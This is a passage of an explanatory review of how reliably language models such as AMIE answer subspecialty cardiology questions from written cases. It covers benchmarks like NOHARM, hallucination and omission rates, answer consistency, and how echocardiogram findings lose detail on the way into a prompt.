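# Language models on complex subspecialty questions: how reliable they are, and what randomized trials show when generalist clinicians use them

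## Generalists, subspecialists and the studies that test AI advice

Large language models (LLMs) are programs trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions in ordinary language. Researchers are testing them as a source of advice on rare and complex diseases, where experts are few and the clinician who sees the patient often has no training in the disease. A subspecialist is a clinician trained in a narrow part of a specialty, such as inherited cardiomyopathies (diseases of the heart muscle). A generalist is the clinician who needs the subspecialist's advice. Even a general cardiologist, with years of training in heart disease, is a generalist when the patient may have an inherited cardiomyopathy. Much of the most detailed evidence comes from cardiology and from AMIE, an experimental system built by Google.

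### Why generalists face subspecialty questions

Large areas of the United States have not even a general cardiologist. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Almost Half of US Counties Have No Cardiologists* (2024), 1,454 of the 3,143 counties had none. Their 22 million residents faced an average round trip of 87.1 miles to the nearest cardiologist, compared with 16.3 miles in the other counties. Subspecialists are scarcer still. The Heart Failure Society of America's release *15 States Have Five or Fewer Advanced Heart Failure Specialists* (2026) puts the national total at 1,523. *Towards Democratization of Subspeciality Medical Expertise* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than half of US states have no subspecialist center for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, the most common inherited disease of the heart muscle.

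Access to specialists is similarly limited elsewhere, though the evidence is patchier. *Genetic testing for inherited arrhythmia syndromes and cardiomyopathies* reports a survey answered by 357 physicians from 69 countries, about 40% of whom had a dedicated clinic or genetic service for inherited heart disease at their institution. The share across all hospitals is probably lower, since 63% of the respondents worked at university hospitals. *Healthcare access, symptom burden, and psychological impact in hypertrophic cardiomyopathy*, a survey across 18 countries, found that almost a third of patients had to travel for more than a day to reach specialized treatment. Ali and colleagues (2025) cite a median wait of 78 days to see a specialist in Canada.

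Under the 2024 US guideline, as reproduced by Guideline Central, the patient's own cardiology team can start evaluation and treatment and provide long-term care. The guideline also lists decisions that may need a specialized center, including how to interpret a genetic test and whether to implant a defibrillator in someone who has not had a cardiac arrest. But somebody has to suspect the disease before anybody can refer the patient, and that first judgement usually falls to a clinician without subspecialty training.

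### Advice from written material alone

Health systems already use electronic consultations, or e-consultations, to serve more patients with the specialists they have. A family doctor sends a specific question about a patient, with the relevant records, over a secure platform. The specialist reads it when time allows and replies without seeing the patient. *Family Physician–to–Hospital Specialist Electronic Consultation and Access to Hospital Care* (Peeters, Reichel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 72 studies of the practice. Median response times ranged from one hour to 39 days, and the median time specialists spent on each answer ranged from 5 to 15 minutes.

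The specialist may have little information about the patient. *Advanced electronic consultation between primary care and cardiology* (Sánchez Castro, Virgos Lamela and colleagues, 2025) describes a Spanish program in which each request includes the patient's history, examination findings and an electrocardiogram, sometimes with an X-ray or blood results. Cardiologists resolved 456 of 1,200 requests (38%) from that material. The share rose to 54.3% once they could also ask for a heart ultrasound recorded in primary care or a tracing that the patient makes during symptoms. However, the program's criteria list suspected hypertrophic cardiomyopathy among the problems that need an in-person visit.

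England has gone furthest in making written advice routine. Since spring 2026, its family doctors have had to use "advice and guidance" before most planned referrals where clinically appropriate, according to the Royal College of Physicians' *Senior doctors could face rising demand under planned care advice reforms* (2026). Requests before referral reached 305,000 in February 2026, up 26% in a year. NHS England's *Specialist advice and elective single point of access* promises an answer within five working days, normally from a named consultant, and lets the family doctor refer anyway. The weak point is specialist time, as half of the senior doctors in the Royal College's 2025 survey had no hours in their job plans for this work.

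An LLM could take the specialist's place in this exchange with little change to its form. The clinician would still send text and receive text back, but within seconds and at any hour. However, there would be no named consultant accountable for the advice. Some funders want AI to do more than advise clinicians. ARPA-H, a US government health research agency, is funding AI agents that would care for heart failure patients directly between visits, and cites counties without a cardiologist as one reason.

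### Inherited cardiomyopathies and their tests

A cardiomyopathy is a disease of the heart muscle. In hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, the wall of the left ventricle, the main pumping chamber, is too thick, and the thickening is not fully explained by high blood pressure or another extra load on the heart. The American Heart Association's *2024 HCM Guideline for the Management of HCM Slide Deck* (2024) gives a threshold of 15 mm for adults, but 13 or 14 mm is enough if the patient has a family history of the disease or carries a causative gene variant. The same ultrasound measurement can therefore mean disease in one patient and a borderline finding in another, sometimes because of a family history that someone has to ask about.

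In dilated cardiomyopathy, the chamber stretches and pumps weakly. About 20 to 30% of cases run in families, according to *Implementing a clinical scientist-led screening clinic for hypertrophic and dilated cardiomyopathies*. It gives a prevalence of 1 in 250 to 500 for hypertrophic and dilated cardiomyopathy, the two most common types. Arrhythmogenic right ventricular cardiomyopathy is rarer, at around 1 in 5,000. Fat and fibrous tissue gradually replace the muscle, mainly in the right ventricle. *Atypical Late Presentation of Arrhythmogenic Right Ventricular Cardiomyopathy* describes the risk of sudden death in young people, especially during sport.

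Missing a case of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy matters mainly because the patient may die suddenly. *Sudden cardiac arrest* reports that between 0.5 and 2% of patients with the disease die of cardiovascular causes each year, and that sudden cardiac arrest accounts for a large proportion of those deaths. An implanted defibrillator can shock the heart out of a lethal rhythm, but patients won't get one without a diagnosis. Doctors may offer the device for a single major warning sign, such as a heart wall at least 30 mm thick, a faint that seems to have been caused by a rhythm disturbance, or a close relative who died suddenly of the disease at 50 or younger. O'Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of US patients with the disease are undiagnosed.

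A missed case also leaves relatives unexamined. These diseases are usually dominant, so each parent, sibling and child of a patient has about a 50% chance of having inherited the disease. For dilated cardiomyopathy, *Clinical care of family members of patients with dilated cardiomyopathy* advises an electrocardiogram and cardiac imaging for all of them. If the patient has a variant that clearly causes disease, relatives can take a genetic test, and those without the variant can usually stop having check-ups. If the variant turns out to be harmless, those relatives will have stopped their check-ups for no good reason. Laboratories sometimes reclassify variants, and the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2024) calls for reviewing the classification every two to three years.

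Six kinds of test supply most of the evidence for a diagnosis.

| Test | What it records | Use in cardiomyopathy |
|---|---|---|
| Electrocardiogram (ECG) | The heart's electrical activity over some seconds, through electrodes on the skin | Early signs of muscle disease, faults in electrical conduction |
| Echocardiogram | Moving ultrasound pictures, at rest or with exercise | Wall thickness, chamber size, pumping strength, blood flow |
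| Cardiac MRI | Detailed magnetic resonance pictures, often with a contrast agent | Scar in the muscle, sometimes before the pump weakens |
| Ambulatory (Holter) monitor | A continuous ECG over a day or more of ordinary life | Brief abnormal rhythms that a resting ECG misses |
| Cardiopulmonary exercise test | Breathing gases, heart rate and ECG under rising effort | How far the disease limits the patient |
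| Genetic test | Variants in genes with a link to heart-muscle disease | A probable cause, and a test for relatives |

Each test usually ends in a written report, and a text-only system receives only those reports, not the pictures or tracings behind them. The genetic result is text from the start, but it still needs interpretation. A laboratory may report a "variant of uncertain significance", meaning that nobody yet knows whether it causes disease. *Integrating Genetic Counseling in Cardiology Clinics* lists misinterpretation and poor follow-up of uncertain variants among the known dangers of genetic testing.

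### Language models and AMIE

An LLM learns by predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents, and further training shapes it to answer questions. A general-purpose model is meant for any task. Developers adapt one to medicine either by continuing its training on medical material or by giving it instructions, worked examples and search tools. AMIE, short for Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, has had both. Google's researchers first trained it to take a patient's history and reach a diagnosis in conversation, using medical questions, summaries, real consultations and simulated dialogues in which the system practiced against itself with automated feedback. They tested it with patient actors in text chats that imitated primary care. *Advancing AMIE towards specialist care and real-world validation* (Karthikesalingam and Natarajan, 2024) describes how they then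 turned to specialist medicine. They chose not to train AMIE further for inherited heart disease, because many rare diseases could never supply enough material. Instead, AMIE worked from four example cases, searched the web for guidelines, and criticized and revised its own first draft.

### What each study design can show

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference answers. It is good for comparing models because it costs little to run and researchers can rerun it on every new model. However, it measures the model alone, and a high score may partly reflect questions that appeared in the model's training data.

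In a blinded reader study, experts grade answers without knowing who wrote them. O'Sullivan and colleagues gave AMIE and three general cardiologists the same text reports on 204 patients, and subspecialists chose between the answers. The subspecialists also checked each answer separately for clinically significant errors (broadly, those that could affect the patient's care), for content that did not belong there, including hallucinations (statements with no basis in the case or in fact), and for omissions, such as a forgotten plan to screen the family. This design can show how experts rate the model's answers compared with a generalist's. However, graders may still guess who wrote an answer from its style.

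A before-and-after comparison measures what changes when clinicians get help. In the same study, the cardiologists returned two months later, saw their own answers beside AMIE's, and revised them if they wished. Any improvement combines the effect of AMIE's help with that of a second look, and no analysis can separate the two without a group that took the second look unaided.

Studies of e-consultation suggest how far this can mislead. In one study collected by Peeters and colleagues, the share of patients at an ear, nose and throat service who needed no referral rose from 14% to 39% after the service introduced e-consultations. In a large randomized trial across many specialties, referrals fell only 6% more with e-consultation than without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The two studies differ in specialty and in what they counted, so the gap between their results is not a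 clean measure of bias. In England, Rolewicz, Bagri and Scobie (2026), in *Will specialist advice and guidance reduce the waiting list for planned care*, found that requests that ended without a referral rose 18% in a year, while referrals still rose 3%. National totals cannot show whether referrals would have risen faster without the scheme, or whether some of those patients would never have been referred anyway.

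Randomization deals with this problem. In a randomized trial on written cases, often called vignettes, chance decides which clinicians or which cases get the model's help. The two groups are then similar on average in everything else, including how often clinicians look at each case, so a difference in answers beyond what chance would produce comes from the help. These trials still compare only written plans, so no patient can refuse a scan or misunderstand an instruction, and someone else has already chosen the tests.

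To learn how AI advice affects patients, researchers need trials in clinics, where they often randomize groups, such as all the patients of one clinician. Otherwise, a doctor could apply what they learned from the model to control patients. This cluster-randomized design requires more patients, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes. Suppose 20 doctors see 50 patients each, and the correlation between outcomes within one doctor's practice is 0.05, where 0 means no resemblance. The effective sample shrinks by a factor of 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.05, or 3.45, so the 1,000 patients provide about as much information as 290 patients with uncorrelated outcomes.

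Randomized trials are rare in the neighboring field of e-consultation. Only 2 of the 72 studies in the review by Peeters and colleagues were randomized, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence low or very low. They still recommended nonrandomized designs for future work, because trials are costly and deny the control group a useful service. The second objection is weaker for a tool whose usefulness is still uncertain.

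### Odds ratios and confidence intervals

Trials often report their results as odds ratios. If 10 of 100 answers written with a model's help contain a serious error, compared with 20 of 100 written without it, the odds of an error are 10 to 90 (0.11) with help and 20 to 80 (0.25) without. The odds ratio is 0.11 divided by 0.25, or about 0.44. A value of 1 would mean no difference, and a value below 1 means fewer errors with help. The risk of an error falls by half, from 20% to 10%, so the risk ratio is 0.5. The odds ratio and the risk ratio differ more when the event is common. If good answers rise from 60% to 80%, the odds ratio is 2.67, although good answers are only a third more frequent.

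A 95% confidence interval shows how precisely a study has estimated a number. If researchers repeated the study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. For the imaginary trial, the interval around 0.44 runs from 0.20 to 1.01. It just includes 1, so the data are consistent with anything from a large benefit to none. With 400 answers in each group and the same error rates, the interval narrows to between 0.30 and 0.67, and "no difference" no longer fits the data well. Both calculations treat every answer as independent. If a few doctors wrote them all, the correct interval would be wider.

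## How reliably models answer subspecialty questions from a written case

The best LLMs now correctly answer almost every multiple-choice question on medical licensing exams. eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Google's Gemini scored 97.4% on US exam questions in a 2026 comparison of five AI systems. Scores were much lower a few years ago. *Large Language Models in Cardiology* (2026), a review of research up to April 2024, describes a test in which ChatGPT-3.5 correctly answered 33 of 88 questions for physicians and ChatGPT-4 answered 58.

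Models that do well on exam questions do not always do well on the questions doctors send to specialists, and vice versa. An exam question usually lists the correct answer among a few wrong ones, whereas a family doctor writing to a cardiologist gives no such list, may leave out something important, and needs a plan with several parts. *AI in respiratory care* compared models on 90 questions from a guideline on chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Kimi K1.5, Grok and Manus were strongest on true-or-false facts, while Gemini 3 did best on open-ended questions. Real records are harder still. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes BRIDGE, a benchmark that researchers used to test 95 models on 87 tasks from real clinical data. Even the strongest models were unreliable on tasks that resemble everyday clinical documentation.

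### Open-ended diagnosis

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, tested seven models, all since superseded, on 67 hard cases with stomach or bowel symptoms. The cases came from Chinese medical casebooks, and the researchers dropped any they could find online, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers. The models and 22 gastroenterologists, who had a median of 18.5 years' experience, each listed possible diagnoses and picked the most likely one.

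Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the models, picked the right diagnosis 48.9% of the time. The gastroenterologists averaged 24.3%, or 37.8% on the answers for which they consulted colleagues, books or search engines. The model's list of diagnoses included the right one, or one that the graders found instructive, 76.1% of the time, compared with 29.5% for the doctors. This second comparison favors the model because it listed 5.6 diagnoses per case, while the doctors listed 1.4.

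The model's advantage over the gastroenterologists was largest outside their own field. In the 42 cases where the underlying disease was not gastrointestinal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the right diagnosis 51.2% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the doctors. A generalist who faces a rare disease is in much the same position as these gastroenterologists with a blood or immune disorder. In the 25 gastrointestinal cases, the model scored 45% and the best gastroenterologist 64%, although with so few cases that difference could be due to chance.

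### Harmful advice and omissions in real consultations

A model can diagnose a case correctly and still recommend a bad plan. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark to measure the harm a model's plan could do. From 4,356 e-consultations that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, they selected 100, ten in each of ten specialties, including cardiology. They changed details to protect patients' identities, and specialists then checked each case and its recommended plan.

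For each case, the researchers listed actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a blood count or sending the patient to the emergency department, for a total of 4,249 actions across all cases. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9, where 7 or more means that it belongs in the plan and 3 or less means that it does not. A model commits an error of omission if it leaves out an action that belongs in the plan, and an error of commission if it recommends one that does not. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

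A separate LLM compared each answer with the list. Its results matched those of physicians who made the same comparisons slightly more closely than the physicians' results matched one another (kappa 0.80 versus 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

The benchmark's current version covers 20 LLMs and four AI tools for clinicians, and most of the testing took place in May and June 2026. Each system gave answers that could cause severe harm in some cases, ranging from 2.9% to 24.6% depending on the system. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors, and their share was higher in the weaker models. For comparison, a doctor who did nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of the cases.

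In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5's plan was to hold the next dose, contact her oncologist, refer her urgently to an allergist, and allow desensitization only where intensive care is available. The grader found no errors in this plan. The plan from Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, was to go ahead with the next infusion at a slower rate, after drugs to dampen the reaction. It described a cautious second attempt as reasonable given the patient's wishes. Wu and colleagues present Gemini's answer as the weaker one.

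The omissions are harder to interpret. The grader often marks an action as missing if the answer only implies it, and many of the omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, which a competent doctor might arrange without a reminder. Wu and colleagues accept that some of these are better seen as mistakes a doctor would make by treating the answer as complete. The omissions are harder to excuse this way when the doctor does not know the disease well. A doctor who has never managed an inherited cardiomyopathy may not know that the patient's relatives need an examination, and so may not notice that the answer leaves it out.

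The percentages also depend on how the researchers chose and prepared the cases. They looked for consultations with enough detail and clinical significance and added missing information, which probably made the task easier than a real consultation. Eight LLMs proposed the actions on the lists, so a useful action that none of them proposed could go uncounted. With only ten cases per specialty, a single severe error would change a model's result in cardiology, for example, by ten percentage points. The benchmark is therefore much better for comparing models across medicine than for measuring one model's safety in a particular specialty.

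### General-purpose models and tools for clinicians

Several companies offer LLM tools for clinicians, such as OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. Many of these tools search medical articles and guidelines and base their answers on what they find, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. In NOHARM, the four tools of this kind had the lowest rates of severe error, with no clear differences among them. As a group, they also scored better than the four best general-purpose models on a measure that combines omissions and bad recommendations, weighted by severity.

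Vishwanath and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. They compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On exam questions, Gemini scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. The gap was wider on HealthBench, a public benchmark of open-ended health conversations from OpenAI, which also makes GPT. eMarketer reports that GPT scored 88.0% on it, and the two clinical tools 62.6% and 61.3%.

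A peer reviewer saw "fundamental flaws" in the first version of the study. One problem was that general-purpose models may have been trained on the public questions and their answers. The researchers responded by adding 100 questions from physicians, according to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026). For each question, three blinded physicians from a panel of twelve ranked the answers for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, and the general-purpose models again did best.

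Both vendors objected to the study. UpToDate criticized its small sample and its lack of a rigorous clinical standard for correct answers. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, because the researchers had asked for access to its system to power a tool of their own. The researchers stand by their results and their disclosures. A later preprint found that OpenEvidence performed better, but the company had helped develop the data collection and had paid the physicians who judged the answers.

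Differences in method could explain part of the conflict between NOHARM and Vishwanath's study. Physicians who rank whole answers may reward fluent writing, as Marzyeh Ghassemi, an AI researcher at MIT, suggested to Spichak, while style earns no credit on NOHARM's checklist. Prompts also affected the results. When Wu and colleagues added instructions to give a complete plan, the general-purpose models improved and the clinical tools got worse, although the clinical tools stayed ahead. The team could also run automated tests only on tools whose makers gave them access, which may have favored companies that were confident in their products.

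Smaller studies in single specialties disagree just as much. *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care* reports that blinded raters at several centers preferred ChatGPT-5 Thinking to OpenEvidence and to Prof. Valmed, a certified medical device in Europe, though the results did not justify relying on any of the systems alone. In *Battle of the Bots*, OpenEvidence and Microsoft Copilot performed best among 15 AI tools on 126 questions about bone and joint infections. In *GastroGPT*, blinded experts gave a model customized for gastroenterology 8.3 out of 10 on simulated cases, and gave the general-purpose models of its time between 5.6 and 7.8.

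On this evidence, a buyer can infer little from a medical label about which system will give the better answer. The ranking depends on the version, the prompt and the scoring method. Individual doctors seem to choose by task. Adam Rodman, a senior author on NOHARM, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose and a general-purpose model for a second opinion on a tricky case.

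### Where wrong answers come from

Yang and colleagues sorted 928 wrong answers from the seven models by apparent cause. Five of the gastroenterologists did the same with 224 of their own wrong answers. The table shows the causes as shares of all wrong answers for the three strongest models and the doctors. Poor reasoning accounts for most of the doctors' wrong answers that the table leaves out.

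| Who answered | Missing knowledge | Ignored clues | Misread clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 72.9% | 18.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 55.6% | 38.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 39.1% | 54.7% |
| Five gastroenterologists | 64.3% | 10.7% | 15.6% |

The doctors mostly failed because they did not know enough about the disease. The strongest models almost never failed for that reason, but they overlooked findings in the case or drew the wrong conclusion from them. This contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, since the doctors could report what they had not known, while the researchers had to infer a model's failings from its text. Still, missing knowledge explained 32.3% of the wrong answers from Gemini 1.0 Pro, a weaker model, so such errors do seem to become less common as models improve. Searching guidelines can also fix them, but it helps much less if the model finds the right guideline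 and overlooks the one finding in the record that makes it apply.

Models may also choose familiar associations over correct ones. In *Battle of the Bots*, for example, one question was about risk factors for infection after a fracture. The guideline names smoking, but most of the models chose better-known conditions such as diabetes, kidney disease or high blood pressure. This tendency is worrying when models advise on rare diseases, where the familiar explanation is often wrong.

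Yang and colleagues found hallucinations in 685 of 1,876 model answers, with rates ranging from 21.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 62.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models often invented details that supported their diagnosis. However, answers with hallucinations were hardly more likely to be wrong than answers without them. A doctor who spots an invented finding therefore learns little about whether the diagnosis is right, and one who misses it may overestimate the evidence for the diagnosis.

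Overconfidence makes all of these errors harder to notice. Wu and colleagues observe that models cannot reliably indicate when an answer is uncertain or beyond the limits of their knowledge, and that an incomplete answer looks the same as a complete one. A specialist might write that a case is outside their experience or that they need to see the scan, but a model that gives a full plan without such a caveat doesn't show the generalist which answers to check.

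Some of these faults have become much rarer since Yang's study. OpenAI found hallucinations in 15.8% of GPT-4o's answers to difficult health conversations, but in only 1.6% of those from GPT-5 with extended reasoning. Errors in urgent situations fell from 20.6% to 0.4%. OpenAI wrote the benchmark and tested its own models, so these figures warrant some caution, but the drops are very large. Omissions have been more persistent, and were still the main source of severe errors in NOHARM in mid-2026.

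### Average accuracy and reliability

An average score doesn't show how much a model's answers vary. Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly. One always fails on the same kind of case, so doctors can learn not to use it for those cases. The other fails unpredictably and may answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly the next, which makes it harder to use safely.

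Yang and colleagues asked every model about each case four times, with the randomness setting at its minimum. They measured agreement between the runs with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha ranged from 0.555 for Gemini 1.0 Pro to 0.780 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is moderate at best. Yet the share of cases that Claude 3.5 Sonnet diagnosed correctly stayed between 46.3% and 52.2% in all four runs. A stable average can therefore hide changes in individual answers, which matter because a patient receives only one of them. *AI in respiratory care* found stable performance over seven days, which could hide similar changes.

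A reliable model should also give the same advice when irrelevant details change. To test this, Wu and colleagues had an LLM propose 20 changes to each case, such as an extra item in the medical history. Specialists selected ten per case that would alter the presentation but not the correct recommendations. This gave 1,000 variants, some with the kinds of distractors found in real medical records. Every model did worse on the variants than on the original cases. The clinical tools' performance dropped less than that of the general-purpose models, perhaps because searching for guidelines keeps their answers more consistent.

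Small error rates add up over many patients. If a model makes a serious error in 5% of its answers, the probability that one answer is free of serious errors is 0.95. For 20 independent answers, the probability that all of them are free of serious errors is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 0.36. The probability of at least one serious error is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

A model with the lowest rate of potentially severe errors in NOHARM, 2.9%, would have about a 44% chance of making at least one such error in 20 answers. To reduce that chance to 5%, it could make such an error only about once in 390 answers.

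These calculations assume that errors are independent, but often they are not. In NOHARM, results on variants of the same case were strongly correlated (between 0.5 and 0.85), so a model that fails on one version will tend to fail on the others. If a doctor asks about 20 similar patients, the expected number of errors is still one, but the chance of at least one error is lower than 64%, and an error that does occur may affect many of those patients. Somebody at a hospital may eventually notice the pattern when an error repeats, but many patients may be harmed first.

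Shared errors also limit the value of a second opinion from another model. In *Battle of the Bots*, all or most of the tools failed on some of the same questions, often where the evidence was thin or a recommendation was easy to miss. Two models that each made serious errors in 5% of answers would both be wrong in only 1 in 400 cases if their errors were independent, but shared errors make this more likely. Wu and colleagues found that a second model can still help. Having a model review another model's answer scored 2.6 percentage points higher on the study's combined measure than having it review its own. The gains depended on a strong model making the final decision, and some combinations did no better than a single model.

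### Current models and the models in trials

Scores on tests of clinical work are still rising. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports scores of 51.8 for GPT-5.5, 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 64.7 for GPT-6 Astra on HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of tasks for clinicians. On HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health conversations, the three models scored 31.5, 33.1 and 36.6. Both benchmarks score how well answers meet the graders' criteria on a scale from 0 to 100, so a score of 64.7 does not mean that 35.3% of the answers were dangerous.

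OpenAI adjusts the scores for length because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion without necessarily being more useful. On HealthBench Professional, a model loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-5.5 scored 57.2 before the adjustment, but its answers averaged 3,818 characters, so the adjustment lowered its score by more than five points. Scoring choices like this make it risky to compare numbers across studies. GPT-5.2 scored 88.0% on HealthBench in Vishwanath's study, while OpenAI reports 58.3 for the newer GPT-6 Astra on the benchmark of the same name.

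In late October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led the *Healthcare & Medical Index*, a broader ranking by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, with a score of 58. Medical and health knowledge makes up 25% of the index, and avoiding hallucinations 10%. Most of the rest measures skills such as using software and reasoning over long documents, which matter in a hospital but are only indirectly relevant to a consultation on a rare disease.

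Clinical trials lag well behind these models. Companies release several new versions in the time researchers take to choose a model, recruit clinicians, collect and grade the answers, and publish. Most completed trials therefore tested models that better ones have since replaced. The study of AMIE on 204 heart patients and a well-known physician trial of GPT-4 both date from 2024. Wu and colleagues ran a randomized study in April 2026 with GPT-5.4, the strongest model under their instructions at the time, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by early September.

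Newer models can score much higher than older ones. On HealthBench, OpenAI measured 32.0% for GPT-4o and 67.2% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. On the hard version, the scores were 0 and 46.2%. These older scores are not adjusted for length, so they are not comparable with those in the GPT-6 Astra system card. A current model would probably give better advice than a trial of a model from GPT-4o's generation suggests.

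A stronger model could change any finding that depends mainly on the quality of the advice. It could hallucinate less, omit fewer parts of a plan, and outperform generalists on cases where an older model only matched them. If clinicians use its advice, their own answers should improve too. So a trial that found no benefit from an older model is weak evidence that current models are useless. It is safer to generalize from a trial that found a benefit, because the benefit would probably carry over to a better model if clinicians used both in the same way.

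That condition may not hold. In the randomized study by Wu and colleagues, doctors often left good recommendations from GPT-5.4 out of their plans, and a better model would not necessarily fix this. As serious errors become rarer, doctors may also check less carefully and miss more of those that remain. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports that most comparisons between physicians and AI are based on written cases, but higher scores on those cases do not show that patients do better.

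A model's accuracy also depends on the information it receives. When Yang and colleagues reduced their cases to the admission notes and basic laboratory tests, the share of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lists that included a correct or instructive diagnosis fell from 76.1% to 45.1%. A newer model would probably do better with the same short record and might suggest the missing tests, but it would not have their results.

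## What is lost when a person turns test results into text

Someone has to describe a patient's heart in writing before a text-only model can answer a question about it. For an echocardiogram, people record the scan, measure it, write a report, shorten the report and put the shortened version into a prompt. Each step can lose information or introduce errors, and the model receives only the final text.

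### One echocardiogram, from probe to prompt

O'Sullivan and colleagues published the text that AMIE received about a 69-year-old with a subtle form of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. Ten terse sentences describe the echocardiogram. The left ventricle is normal in size and pumps vigorously. The septum, the wall between the two ventricles, is mildly thickened, and cords of the mitral valve swing toward it as the heart contracts, which can narrow the passage through which blood leaves the ventricle. The pressure difference across that passage, called the gradient, was 24 mmHg when the patient strained against a closed airway.

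A sonographer records such a scan by pressing a probe against the chest and saving short clips from standard positions. Bone and lung block ultrasound, so part of the heart wall may never appear clearly, and thickening confined to the tip of the heart is easy to miss. The gradient depends on how hard the patient strains, and it is missing if nobody asks the patient to strain. If the text doesn't mention the tip, a model cannot tell whether it looked normal or nobody could see it.

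The request also affects what the sonographer looks for, and requests often leave out relevant background. AuntMinnie's *Can LLMs fill the communication gap with referring clinicians?* describes a study of imaging requests at the University of California, San Francisco. Clinicians' reasons for a scan received the top rating for comprehensiveness only 6.64% of the time, compared with 37.14% for reasons that Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted from the patients' notes. Much of the missing background was therefore already in the record.

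Next, somebody freezes a frame and marks the edges of the wall. A slanted cut makes the wall look thicker than it is. For the gradient, the machine measures the speed of the blood, v, in meters per second, and calculates 4v² to get a value in mmHg. However, it detects only motion along the ultrasound beam. If the beam were 27 degrees off, blood moving at 2.74 m/s would register as about 2.45 m/s, and a true gradient of 30 mmHg, the level from which cardiologists usually diagnose obstruction, would become 24. Sonographers try to line up the beam with the flow, but readers can't tell from the number in the report whether they succeeded.

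The reader of the scan then turns the clips and measurements into phrases. This patient's text describes the thickening of the septum as "mild" but gives no measurement in millimeters, although a millimeter or two can decide the diagnosis. It also includes "LV V1 at rest is 15mmHg", but "LV V1" usually stands for a speed, and mmHg is a unit of pressure. This may be a gradient under the wrong label or a typing error, and only someone with access to the original measurements could find out.

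More information is lost when somebody shortens the report. The summary describes the gradient during straining as lower than on an earlier scan, but omits the earlier figure. Little has changed if that figure was 26 mmHg, but if it was 60, the patient once had a clear obstruction that a drug may since have reduced.

Finally, somebody chooses what goes into the prompt. AMIE received no history or physical examination for any patient in the study, so even with an exact measurement it could not have applied the lower threshold for people with a family history. Its answer did include a question about sudden deaths in the family and suggest an MRI to map the thickening. Despite its gaps, the text was enough for AMIE to correctly name hypertrophic cardiomyopathy as the likely diagnosis and recommend referral, whereas a general cardiologist with the same text saw no genetic heart disease and no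 need to refer.

Models can catch some mistakes that show in the wording, such as a lump described as on the left in one sentence and on the right in the next. RSNA's *Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports* describes a test in which two models both flagged the same type of error in 606 of 55,339 real chest X-ray reports. But nothing in the wording shows that a septum recorded as 12 mm should have been 15 mm, because 12 mm is a plausible thickness.

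### How much readers disagree about the same heart

Researchers estimate this kind of error by having two people measure the same patients. They often summarize the result as an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is 1 if the two people agree perfectly and close to 0 if their disagreements are much larger than the real differences between patients.

Ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat, does fairly well. In *Routine echocardiographic measurements in clinical practice*, two observers reached an ICC of 0.953 and differed by only 1.13 percentage points on average. The typical error of a single measurement was 2.31 points. A difference between two measurements contains two such errors, so it has to exceed

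1.96 × √2 × 2.31 ≈ 6.4 points

before one can be 95% confident that anything has changed. A patient whose ejection fraction falls from 55% in one report to 50% in the next may therefore have the same heart as before. A model that receives only "55%" and "50%" has no margin of error to go by, and might advise a new drug for a decline that never happened.

The same two observers agreed much less about the diameter of the outflow passage, with an ICC of 0.637 and a smallest detectable change of 0.35 cm. Cardiologists square this diameter to calculate how much blood leaves the heart per beat. If a passage is 2 cm wide, overestimating its diameter by 0.35 cm raises the result by 38%.

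Septal thickness matters most for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, and it is among the harder things to measure. In *Echocardiography protocol for early detection of cardiac dysfunction in childhood cancer survivors*, readers at a central laboratory measured the scans of 30 participants. The ICC for septal thickness was 0.51. The average septum was 7.4 mm thick, and 95% of the differences between readers should fall between −4.0 and 2.4 mm. These figures may not apply to thick walls, because the participants had thin ones and two extreme data points strongly influenced part of the analysis. But a borderline 13 mm wall is only 2 mm thinner than a diagnostic 15 mm wall. Even if readers disagreed half as much on thick walls, some patients would have the disease by one reader's measurement but not by the other's.

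The two readers' ICC for ejection fraction was 0.85 in that study and 0.87 in *Reproducibility in Echocardiographic Assessment of Diastolic Function in a Population Based Study*. Both studies used research teams working to a protocol, so readers at a busy clinic and a nearby hospital probably disagree more.

### Why a model cannot restore what the text left out

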